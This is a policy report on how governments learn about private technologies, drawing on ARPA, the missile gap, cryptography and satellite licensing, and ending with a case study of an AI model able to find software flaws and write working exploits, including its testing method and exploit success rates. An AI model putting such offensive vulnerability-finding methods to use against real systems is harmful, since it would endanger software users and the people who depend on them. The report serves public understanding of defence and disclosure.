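According to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*, ARPA first funded a launch vehicle designed by Wernher von Braun's engineers, but the vehicle soon passed to NASA, the new civilian space agency. ARPA kept two other presidential assignments, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests, which dominated its work for about 15 years. In the early 1960s it added smaller technical programmes, starting with materials science, in fields that might produce a surprise.

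ARPA's original purpose was defensive. By 2009, according to DARPA's *Strategic Vision*, the mission had grown to include surprising America's adversaries. DARPA now says its task is to "create and prevent technological surprise". The two aims overlap in practice, because trying to build something is a good way to find out whether an enemy could build it.

DARPA does most of this work through other organisations. Its programme managers come from universities, companies, the armed forces and other agencies, and usually stay for a few years. A manager picks a problem that looks very hard but would matter a great deal if solved, invites proposals, and funds several outside teams. The teams must meet technical targets along the way, and the manager can stop funding those that fall short. Jan Walker, a DARPA spokeswoman, told SpaceNews that the agency contracts outside researchers for "high-risk,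 high-reward research". Many projects fail, and the agency accepts this in order to get the few that succeed.

When the government funds research, it gets knowledge as well as inventions. Researchers who depend on its money have to report what worked, what failed and how long everything took, whereas commercial inventors seldom publish their failures. These reports can be detailed. In May 1957 the official responsible for Vanguard, the Pentagon-funded satellite project, told Eisenhower that the satellite's diameter had shrunk from 30 inches to 20. Eisenhower objected that it was still bigger than the basketball-sized satellite the National Security Council had first discussed, and ordered the scientists to look for savings. He could get this information without a reporting law because he controlled the budget.

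A government can fund research and still judge it poorly. Project AGILE, ARPA's decade-long programme to support American efforts in Vietnam, was highly classified and had little oversight. *DARPA*, a history of the agency's first 60 years, describes much of the project as naive and poorly managed.

ARPA was also an odd remedy for what had gone wrong in 1957. Both the Army and the Navy had workable satellite proposals two years before Sputnik, so the United States was not short of technical ideas. More research might have helped officials better estimate the power of Soviet rockets, and Quarles's admission suggests that they needed that help. But it would not have led Eisenhower to treat the satellite as urgent or to tell the public what he knew.

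### The missile gap

Fear after Sputnik soon led to the opposite error, overestimating Soviet missile forces. Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs earlier and in greater numbers than the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, attributes this belief to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and real Soviet successes in missile tests.

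Shortly after Sputnik, an official panel known as the Gaither committee warned that the Soviets might be able to attack with 100 ICBMs, possibly by late 1959. The National Security Council's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting* also records the panel's fear that such a force would seriously threaten America's nuclear bombers, and that existing defence plans would not protect civilians. As late as June 1961, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers.

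Better evidence came mainly from aerial and satellite photographs. U-2 flights had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 but left much of the country uncovered. From August 1960, American Corona satellites photographed far more of it. In September 1961, after studying the new pictures and other intelligence, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Gaither panel's figure for 1959 was four to ten times higher than their new estimate for 1961. The United States was ahead, and the administration of John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned partly on the missile gap, had to admit that the Soviet lead was imaginary.

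The Gaither panel had described what the Soviets might be able to do, and a cautious planner could reasonably prepare for that. But a possible force is easily mistaken for a probable one, especially when the rival boasts about it. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief in Soviet superiority, and the Soviet Union had just put a satellite into orbit. Bird and Bird write that Soviet successes in 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at the same time. The corrected estimate gave officials a firmer basis for deciding which weapons they needed and exposed Khrushchev's bluff during a crisis over Berlin.

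### Does the ARPA model fit frontier AI?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The two events caused similar alarm, but R1 shocked policymakers, while the president's advisers in 1957 had expected Sputnik's launch.

Eisenhower's officials also knew what American rockets could do and what was delaying them, because the government was paying for them. Private investors and customers pay for most of the work on frontier models, so a president who wanted to know why a company's next model was late, or what had worried its engineers, would usually have no contractual right to an answer. This is the best argument from the Sputnik era for a reporting duty, which would replace some of the knowledge the government used to get by funding the work.

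The missile gap suggests that a notice alone would serve governments poorly. A company that announces a remarkable unreleased model puts officials in much the same position as the CIA in August 1957, when it had a Soviet claim about a missile and no way to check it. Officials may spend heavily on the wrong defences if they believe the claim, or be unprepared if they dismiss it. Hands-on testing could give them some of the evidence about AI that Corona's satellite photographs provided about missiles, although a model's abilities are harder to count than launchers in a photograph.

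Governments could also get some of this knowledge through procurement. A defence ministry could ask for early access to new models as a condition of a large contract, then have its staff try them on the ministry's own problems. This would need no new law, and the company would have a commercial reason to cooperate. But a company that did not want the government's business could turn the contract down, whereas a legal duty would still apply to it. A company that accepted could supply a less capable version than the one its engineers use, and the ministry might be slow to criticise a supplier it had come to depend on.

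A government could also give universities and its own laboratories the computing power to train and study large models. DARPA tried a cheaper version of this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The program paid teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws, and several AI companies contributed access to their models. The government learned what those models could do for defenders without training one itself. Public researchers would probably still trail the leading companies, so they would rarely be the first to discover a dangerous capability, and their work would not reveal what a particular company had just trained. But they could tell officials whether a company's claim was plausible and how hard its model would be to copy, which is much of what a government needs to estimate its lead time.

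The CIA received similar advice after Sputnik. A panel of missile experts reviewed its work and concluded that the agency should expand its technical staff immediately. The panel also wanted the CIA to set up direct contact with American missile makers, so that the people assessing Soviet rockets could learn from people who built rockets.

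## What happened when private technologies moved ahead of government control?

The CIA knew too little about rockets after Sputnik, but intelligence agencies knew more about cryptography, the science of codes, than any university or company until the 1970s. British government mathematicians discovered public-key cryptography, which now secures most internet traffic, several years before academics did, yet governments still lost control of the technology. With commercial satellite imagery, American companies needed a licence to operate a satellite, so officials knew roughly what each satellite could capture in images before it was launched.

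### Encryption without a shared secret

*Non-secret encryption*, a short account of the mathematics, notes that until the 1970s all codes required the two people exchanging messages to share a secret key. Armies and embassies could send keys by courier, but this becomes impractical for large groups of strangers. If 1,000 people want to write to one another privately, they need 499,500 keys, one for each pair.

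Public-key cryptography gives each person two keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it. The method needs a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse without an extra piece of information, called a trapdoor.

In a toy example, the receiver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power of 7, the private key, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. To find the private key, the receiver subtracts 1 from each prime, multiplies the results to get 20, and looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. An eavesdropper could do the same after working out that 33 is 3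 times 11, but factoring the product is impractical on ordinary computers when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

James Ellis, of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, had the basic idea first. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), he was inspired by a suggestion that an unknown researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories had made during the Second World War. The person receiving a call could add noise to the line and, knowing what the noise was, subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise. Ellis saw that a receiver who takes part in the encryption does not need to share a secret with the sender. He wrote in 1970 that such a code was possible, but he had no suitable calculation. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, much like the example above, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

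GCHQ kept all of this secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in "New Directions in Cryptography". In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the system now called RSA, after their initials. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. The evidence for its claim comes from its own files, but Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted that the British had made the same discovery.

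What the US government knew is less clear. Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160* presents a memo about locks on nuclear weapons as evidence that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, had the idea in the 1960s, but the connection is speculative. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified". This might mean that the NSA already knew the technique, or only that it considered all advanced cryptography its own.

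### How the NSA tried to keep control

Corrigan-Gibbs draws on the NSA history and on the recollections of people from both sides. In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing articles on cryptography might break laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information. Journalists at *Science* then discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA.

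Hellman asked a Stanford lawyer for advice. In his memo he acknowledged that secrecy about codes had served the Allies well in the Second World War, but he argued that businesses now needed to protect their computers and that weak commercial encryption itself threatened national security. He also said he had tried to stay out of the NSA's way, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid. The lawyer concluded that publication was legal but warned that if a court disagreed, Stanford could not pay Hellman's fine, and he would have to serve any prison sentence himself. In October Hellman presented the work at a conference while two of his students, who had decided not to speak because of the legal risk, stood beside him on stage.

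By then the ideas were spreading quickly. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for a copy of the technical report.

Meyer had written his letter on Bobby Ray Inman's first day as director of the NSA. Inman could not see why academics cared about codes, since the only buyers he knew of outside governments were drug dealers. He went to California to ask the academics and learned that companies would need encryption for their computers. This was the main reason cryptography was about to spread, and the NSA had not noticed it despite having some of the world's best codebreakers.

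Inman then asked an internal panel for advice. It gave him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or rely on voluntary cooperation. He sought a law, but neither Congress nor President Jimmy Carter's administration wanted more Pentagon control over trade or universities. He settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent their papers to the NSA before publication. The system lasted about a decade but collapsed as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

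The NSA had more influence through research funding and technical standards. It was already reviewing cryptography-related grant applications to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds academic research. It approved one from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to the NSA's internal history, the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". When Adleman applied for a grant in 1979, the NSA offered to fund his work directly. He refused because he feared that the NSA would classify his results.

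The Data Encryption Standard was a code that banks and other businesses used widely. The NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the standard's key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key was 256 times easier to break by brute force than a 64-bit one, and a 48-bit key would have been 65,536 times easier. In 1979 NSA director Bobby Inman publicly denied that the agency had tampered with the standard, but declassified documents show that his denial was misleading at best.

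In 1993 President Bill Clinton's administration proposed the Clipper chip, which was meant to offer strong encryption while preserving surveillance. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, and two government agencies would each hold half of the key. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. Privacy groups and technology companies objected, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. Hardly anyone outside government bought the chip, and officials soon abandoned it. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, GCHQ similarly pressed British ministers before the 1997 election to ban public-key encryption unless the state held everyone's private keys.

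American export law classed strong encryption as a weapon, and for much of the 1990s companies could generally sell ordinary software abroad only with encryption keys of about 40 bits. In 1995 a French researcher broke one such key in about eight days using idle computers at his institute. Foreign programmers could write stronger software from published papers, so the controls hurt American exporters without keeping strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. The US government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

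The spread of encryption did less harm than the NSA had feared, at least at first. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than he had expected, so the agency lost less intelligence than it had predicted. Hellman added that even people who use strong encryption often make mistakes that let an agency read their messages. Inman also changed his mind about the policy. After hackers stole parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter jet, he said he should have been asking how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to companies.

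### Licences for satellites

Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act in 1992, when France and Russia were already selling satellite pictures. The Act allowed private American companies to enter the market if they got a licence from the Commerce Department. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences for the department, can attach conditions to protect national security and foreign policy. The government can also order a company to stop collecting or selling images during an emergency, a power known as shutter control.

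Clinton's directive of March 1994 set out how officials should use these powers. They would look favourably on a proposed satellite if similar images were already on sale elsewhere, or soon would be. Licensed companies had to record what they told their satellites to photograph and show the record to the government on request, so officials could find out how customers were using the satellites as well as what the satellites could do.

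A satellite's designers can predict how much detail it will see from basic physics. The smallest detail that a telescope can distinguish on the ground is roughly

$$\frac{1.22\,\lambda h}{D},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of light, $h$ the satellite's height and $D$ the width of its main mirror. Ikonos, the first commercial satellite to take pictures with a resolution of about a metre, had a mirror 0.7 metres wide and orbited 681 kilometres up. For green light the formula gives 0.65 metres, not far from the 0.8 metres it achieved. Officials could do this sum from the plans. The company behind Ikonos got its licence in April 1994 and put the satellite into orbit in September 1999, which gave the military more than five years to prepare for enemies who could buy its pictures.

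When the United States went to war in Afghanistan in October 2001, it bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's pictures of the country instead of using shutter control to order limits on imaging. The deal lasted about two months and cost roughly $1.9 million a month. Critics called it "checkbook shutter control" because it kept the images from journalists and aid agencies as well as from enemies, without an order that someone could have challenged in court. The arrangement was cheap and effective largely because Ikonos had almost no commercial competitors at that level of detail.

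By 2020 foreign competitors were common, and the Trump administration rewrote the rules. An earlier draft had been fairly strict about radar satellites, which can take images through cloud and at night. The Pentagon worried that these satellites could track targets on the ground. According to Breaking Defense's *Commerce slashes restrictions on remote sensing sats* (2020), the draft would have limited radar images to a resolution of 0.25 metres and banned companies from transmitting the data outside the United States.

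The final version, NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), was much more permissive. The Space Review explains that it sorts satellites into three tiers by comparing them with what is already on the market. If foreign companies offer substantially the same data, the satellite goes into Tier 1 and faces few restrictions, because limiting it would achieve little. Tier 2 is for satellites whose only equivalents are American, and Tier 3 is for those with no equivalent. SpaceNews reported that the rule also cut the time allowed for reviewing an application from 120 days to 60. The government can no longer add conditions to a licence once NOAA has issued it, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*.

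### The Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested this system. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that the Californian company first delayed its pictures of the Middle East by 14 days. On 4 April it told customers that, at the government's request, it would withhold pictures of the region indefinitely and release some case by case. *Eyes in the sky go dark* (Free Press Journal) quotes the company's email, which said that officials had asked all providers to do this "voluntarily". Vantor, a competitor, said that the government had not contacted it, but it was already applying its own limits.

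Planet was restoring its Middle East images by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but by November American companies were again restricting pictures of much of the region. The companies had a commercial reason to cooperate because the US government is their main customer.

Iran had other suppliers. In May the State Department sanctioned four companies and other organisations based in China for supplying Iran with satellite images. It said one had photographed American facilities during the war at Iran's request. *Some lawmakers say Trump should confront Xi over Chinese support for Iran* (Boccia, 2026) describes a reported US assessment that a Chinese company's images had supported an Iranian strike on an airbase in Jordan in July, which killed three American soldiers. China denies that its state-owned companies support Iran's war effort, and US officials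 did not allege that Beijing was directly involved (i24NEWS, *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 troops*, 2026). The strike suggests that withholding American images would not have been enough to prevent it, though it does not prove that Iran turned to China because it could not get American images, since Planet had begun restoring access by then.

The restrictions also affected people with no connection to Iran's armed forces. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* opinion video on what the public lost. Early in the war, commercial images had revealed American strikes on civilian targets and more damage to American bases than the administration had admitted. The restrictions made it harder to investigate possible war crimes, monitor Iran's nuclear programme and assess refugees' needs.

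Congress may go further. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). The same article reports that Kevin O'Connell, who ran the Commerce Department's space office when the 2020 rules came out, objected that China could easily supply images of the same places.

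### What the two cases have in common

| | Public-key cryptography | Commercial satellite imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew first? | GCHQ, in secret; possibly the NSA | The company, then the government when it applied for a licence |
| How long did the government's lead last? | Nearly seven years for the basic idea, and about four for Cocks's method | More than five years for Ikonos |
| What did the government do with its knowledge? | GCHQ kept it secret; the NSA later tried to slow its spread | Set licence conditions, bought exclusive images, and asked companies to withhold pictures |
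| Did foreign supply make restriction pointless? | Mostly, since anyone could use the published mathematics | Not in 2001, but largely by 2026 |

Public-key cryptography is weak evidence that governments need to be told about private discoveries. GCHQ discovered it long before the academics did but made little practical use of it. Telling the British government about Diffie and Hellman's work in 1975 would have added almost nothing to what its own mathematicians knew.

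The case better illustrates why knowledge may not help. Ellis and his colleagues could not tell banks and computer companies about the discovery those businesses would one day depend on, and the NSA did not learn that the companies needed encryption until its director went to ask. Rivest's grant application is a closer parallel to a notice about an unreleased AI model. The right agency received it in advance and had experts available to read it, but nobody recognised its importance. A company's notice that it has trained "a more capable general-purpose model" could fail in the same way. A useful notice would have to include test results or examples of what the model had done, and its readers would need to ask questions.

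Hellman could not avoid sensitive topics because the NSA would not tell him what they were, presumably because the list was itself secret. An AI company that does not know the threshold in the US government's classified test might have the same problem, and could train or share a model without realising that officials would consider it dangerous. The Data Encryption Standard also gives companies a reason to be wary of sharing everything with the NSA, which now has a role in testing AI models. The agency breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it may prefer to leave some flaws unfixed.

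Satellite licensing is better evidence that governments benefit from learning about capabilities early. Officials learned about each new capability years before enemies could buy it, and they could benefit without banning it. A commander who knows that anyone can buy one-metre-resolution images of a base can hide equipment, move it more often or use decoys. Unlike a ban on American sales, these precautions remain useful even when a foreign company sells the same images.

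The effect of foreign supply fits into the lead-time test. Let $t_A$ be the date on which hostile actors could get a capability from an American company, and $t_F$ the date on which they could get it elsewhere. The capability reaches them on whichever date comes first, so holding back the American version delays them by at most

$$\max(0,\ t_F-t_A).$$

If a Chinese company will sell an equivalent AI model four months after an American one, withholding the American model for a year gains four months at most. That may be enough time to patch important software, but not to develop a vaccine. If an equivalent is already on sale, withholding the American model gains nothing. The 2020 satellite rules are based on the same reasoning, and a government could apply it to AI by reserving its strictest measures for models with no foreign equivalent. To do that, it would need to know what both the best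 American models and their foreign competitors can do.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nobody has a formula like the one for Ikonos that predicts an AI model's capabilities from its design. Engineers know how much computing power they used and can predict some kinds of average performance, but they have to test the finished model to find out whether it can break into a hospital network. Officials would therefore learn much less from an application submitted before training than they do from a satellite company's plans. What a model can do may also change after testing, because users find new ways to prompt it and programmers connect it to tools that let it do more. Satellites have a milder version of this problem, since better software can extract more information from the same pictures, but the size of a satellite's mirror is fixed once it is in orbit.

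The promise not to add conditions after issuing a licence would therefore be a poor rule for AI. The promise gives satellite companies the certainty they need to finance expensive hardware, and the government gives up little because it already knows what the camera can do. If officials made the same promise about an AI model, they would have no way to respond if its users discovered a dangerous ability a month later.

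AI also changes faster than satellites did. Ikonos took more than five years to go from licence to orbit, so a 120-day review made little difference to how long the military had to prepare. At the 2025 pace that Egan and colleagues described, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete would grow by about 40 percent during a 60-day review and roughly double in 120 days. A government that copied the satellite process would often finish assessing a model after the company had started using a better one.

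Frontier AI is easier for governments to control than cryptography was. The essential idea of RSA fits on a page, and once 7,000 people had asked for the report, no law could have made it secret again. Someone who reads a description of a frontier model still needs enormous computing power and skilled engineers to build an equivalent. Companies can also keep the model's weights, the huge file of numbers that makes it up, on their own computers and sell access to it, as satellite companies sell pictures without handing over the satellite. This advantage lasts until someone steals or publishes the weights.

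But a hostile actor who gets a powerful model may be able to use it immediately. Foreign governments were slow to adopt public-key cryptography because they had to buy or build new equipment and train people to use it properly. This delay gave the NSA years of extra time after the idea became public. A model that can write and run an attack by itself spares its user much of that preparation.

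## What happened when Claude Mythos Preview existed inside one company first?

In February 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Anthropic's staff used the model for six weeks before the company announced it. Some US officials heard about it during those weeks, so the case offers evidence about how a government gets early notice and how much good that notice does.

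### Forty-two days

During training, Anthropic's engineers saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's abilities and risks, the company was worried enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The review was meant to protect Anthropic's own computer systems from the model. Staff started using an early version on 24 February.

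The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, after Anthropic left a draft blog post about it in a data store that anyone could search. The company confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the model existed and said "early access customers" were already trying it. Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.

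Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, and decided not to offer it to the general public. It launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix important software before other developers built similar models. Some of the work was on open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

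In Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*, a company official calls bringing the government in early "a priority from the start" but gives no date for the first briefing. According to the Axios report, that briefing took place by 29 March. Anthropic may have told officials sooner, but if they first heard then, they had nine days' notice of the announcement and learned about the model after some of Anthropic's customers did.

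### Who knew, and who could use the model

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon had collapsed by then. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March, while Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, the Defense Department declared the company a "supply chain risk", which required military contractors to remove its software from their Pentagon work. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A federal judge blocked the designation later that month, but the litigation continued.

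Anthropic nevertheless briefed two civilian agencies before the announcement, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. They were CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps power companies, banks and civilian government departments defend their networks. Anthropic also offered to help the government evaluate the model, though Platformer could not establish whether anyone had accepted. The system card lists "government organizations" among the model's outside testers but does not name them.

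Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still could not use the model. Axios' *Scoop* reported on 21 April that the NSA was using it and that CAISI was reportedly testing it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had tried to blacklist Anthropic. CISA got full access in about the second week of June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. That was about two months after the announcement and 15 weeks after internal use began. At almost the same time, Anthropic released a stronger successor, Mythos 5, which the US government restricted within days.

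Other civilian agencies fared worse. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* cites people familiar with the matter who described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and near-silence from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House. "Nobody briefed us," one of them said. Anthropic held its own briefings for the agencies' technology chiefs in early May. State officials relied partly on vendors. Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a 28 April bulletin from California's emergency services office, cites a security company's account of how Anthropic described the model.

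| Body | When officials heard from Anthropic | When they could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Before 7 April | Reportedly testing it by 21 April |
| NSA | No public date | By 21 April |
| CISA | Before 7 April | About the second week of June |
| Treasury Department | No public date | Still negotiating on 21 April |
| Technology chiefs of federal agencies | Early May | Many still had no access in June |

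### What the model could do

An attacker who finds a flaw in a program still needs an exploit, which is code or data that uses the flaw to gain something valuable, such as control of the computer. Anthropic's earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but Mythos Preview could do both.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's security researchers tested the model. They put a program and its source code on a system with no internet connection and prompted the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, and ran the program to check them. The researchers ran many copies at once, each focused on a different file, then used another copy to assess whether each reported flaw was real and important.

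The model found thousands of flaws it rated severe, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Given a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the researchers repeated the experiment. In a separate test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets and Opus 4.6 took control of none.

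Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do any of this. The skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work, so a rule that covered only models designed for hacking would have missed Mythos Preview. Other developers were making the same improvements and could expect similar results.

When Anthropic made the announcement, more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed, so the company could not safely publish the details. Instead, it published digital fingerprints of some findings so that outsiders could later check that it had not invented them. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that an early outside check by the UK AI Security Institute found the model better than its predecessors at cyberattacks but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably by itself.

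### How exclusive was the capability?

Critics soon argued that cheaper models could do much of the same work. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, a 17-year-old mistake in the FreeBSD operating system, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws "just not true".

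Fort's result is weaker evidence because he knew from Anthropic's announcement that the flaw existed. It is harder to find an unknown flaw in a large program than to recognise one that has already been described. But there is other evidence that Anthropic was not alone in finding these flaws. In June VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on software flaws, found several cases in which maintainers had apparently released a fix before Anthropic told them about the problem. AISLE had found and repaired one such flaw, in the encryption library OpenSSL, well before Anthropic reported it.

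Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) largely settles the argument by treating the two skills separately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit writing. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

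The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. After the launch, the number of severe flaws published by 21 large organisations rose to 142 percent above their 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and spending a similar sum on older models might have uncovered many of the same flaws. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws mattered.

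The date on which hostile actors could use the capability, $t_H$ in the lead-time test, therefore differed for each skill. Anyone willing to pay for enough computing could probably have found a good share of these flaws before 24 February, so secrecy about Mythos Preview gave defenders little extra time to fix them. The ability to write exploits reliably was much rarer. In April Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, estimated that openly downloadable models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, after which criminals could also turn those bugs into weapons. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said in June that the company expected many others to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

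Epoch AI's results also complicate the case for notifying governments on the first day of internal use. Epoch distinguished an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, from the much stronger version that Glasswing partners received in April. Officials who tested the model only in February would have underestimated what Anthropic had six weeks later.

### How long a repair takes

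A newly found flaw remains dangerous until someone has confirmed it, told the program's maintainers, written a patch and persuaded users to install it. AI has sped up the search for flaws much more than it has any of these steps.

Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check what its models find. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about 25 a day since internal use began, and confirmed 94 percent of those reviewed. At that pace, they would need roughly three more years to finish the backlog, even if they skipped the reports Anthropic had already sent to maintainers unchecked.

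The confirmed total is also generous, because it includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). In the November update, Anthropic lowered some of its other totals because many of the flaws it had reported turned out to be duplicates of one another.

After confirming a flaw, the finder usually keeps the details secret for up to 90 days while the maintainers write a patch, and for about another 45 days once the patch is out. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that severe flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average covered only the 75 flaws patched by then, out of 530 severe ones reported, so the final figure will probably be longer. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

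Installing fixes takes longest. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days for others. Moody's based these numbers on data from February 2026, before Glasswing, and warned that they might have changed.

| Step | Recent figure | Main weakness of the figure |
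|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | 17% of candidates reviewed by 2 November | Covers open-source software only |
| Write the patch | Two weeks on average for severe flaws | Leaves out flaws that nobody had yet fixed |
| Install the patch | Median of 87 days for flaws under attack, 107 for others | Predates Glasswing |

Attackers move faster. In the third quarter of 2026, the security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers had newly begun to exploit. The average gap between publication and attack was three days, and attackers began exploiting 71 percent of the flaws within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A patch can help them, because comparing the old and new code reveals where the mistake was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known but not yet widely patched flaws into working exploits,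 which makes slow patching more dangerous.

### Seven months of Glasswing

Anthropic's count of patched flaws has grown slowly. On 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched (6 percent), according to a message archived by Openwall (2026), a project that hosts security mailing lists. By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 reported and 629 patched (12 percent).

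VulnCheck judged the results more harshly. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 individual findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 4,866 flaws Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers had no recorded fix. By these figures, only about 4 percent of the reported flaws were fixed.

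The German site KIberblick compared the two tallies in *Glasswing* (2026) and found that both came from Anthropic's data. It reports that the larger number includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, while Garrity used the ledger's narrower "fixed" label. The 12 percent figure is therefore the better estimate of repairs, and it is still low. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck ended its article with an advertisement for its own products.

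Neither tally covers what Glasswing's partners did to their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Businesses that used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to check their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies employed engineers and could change their code without outside permission. The open-source figures therefore understate what Glasswing achieved, though no public count covers all the partners' repairs.

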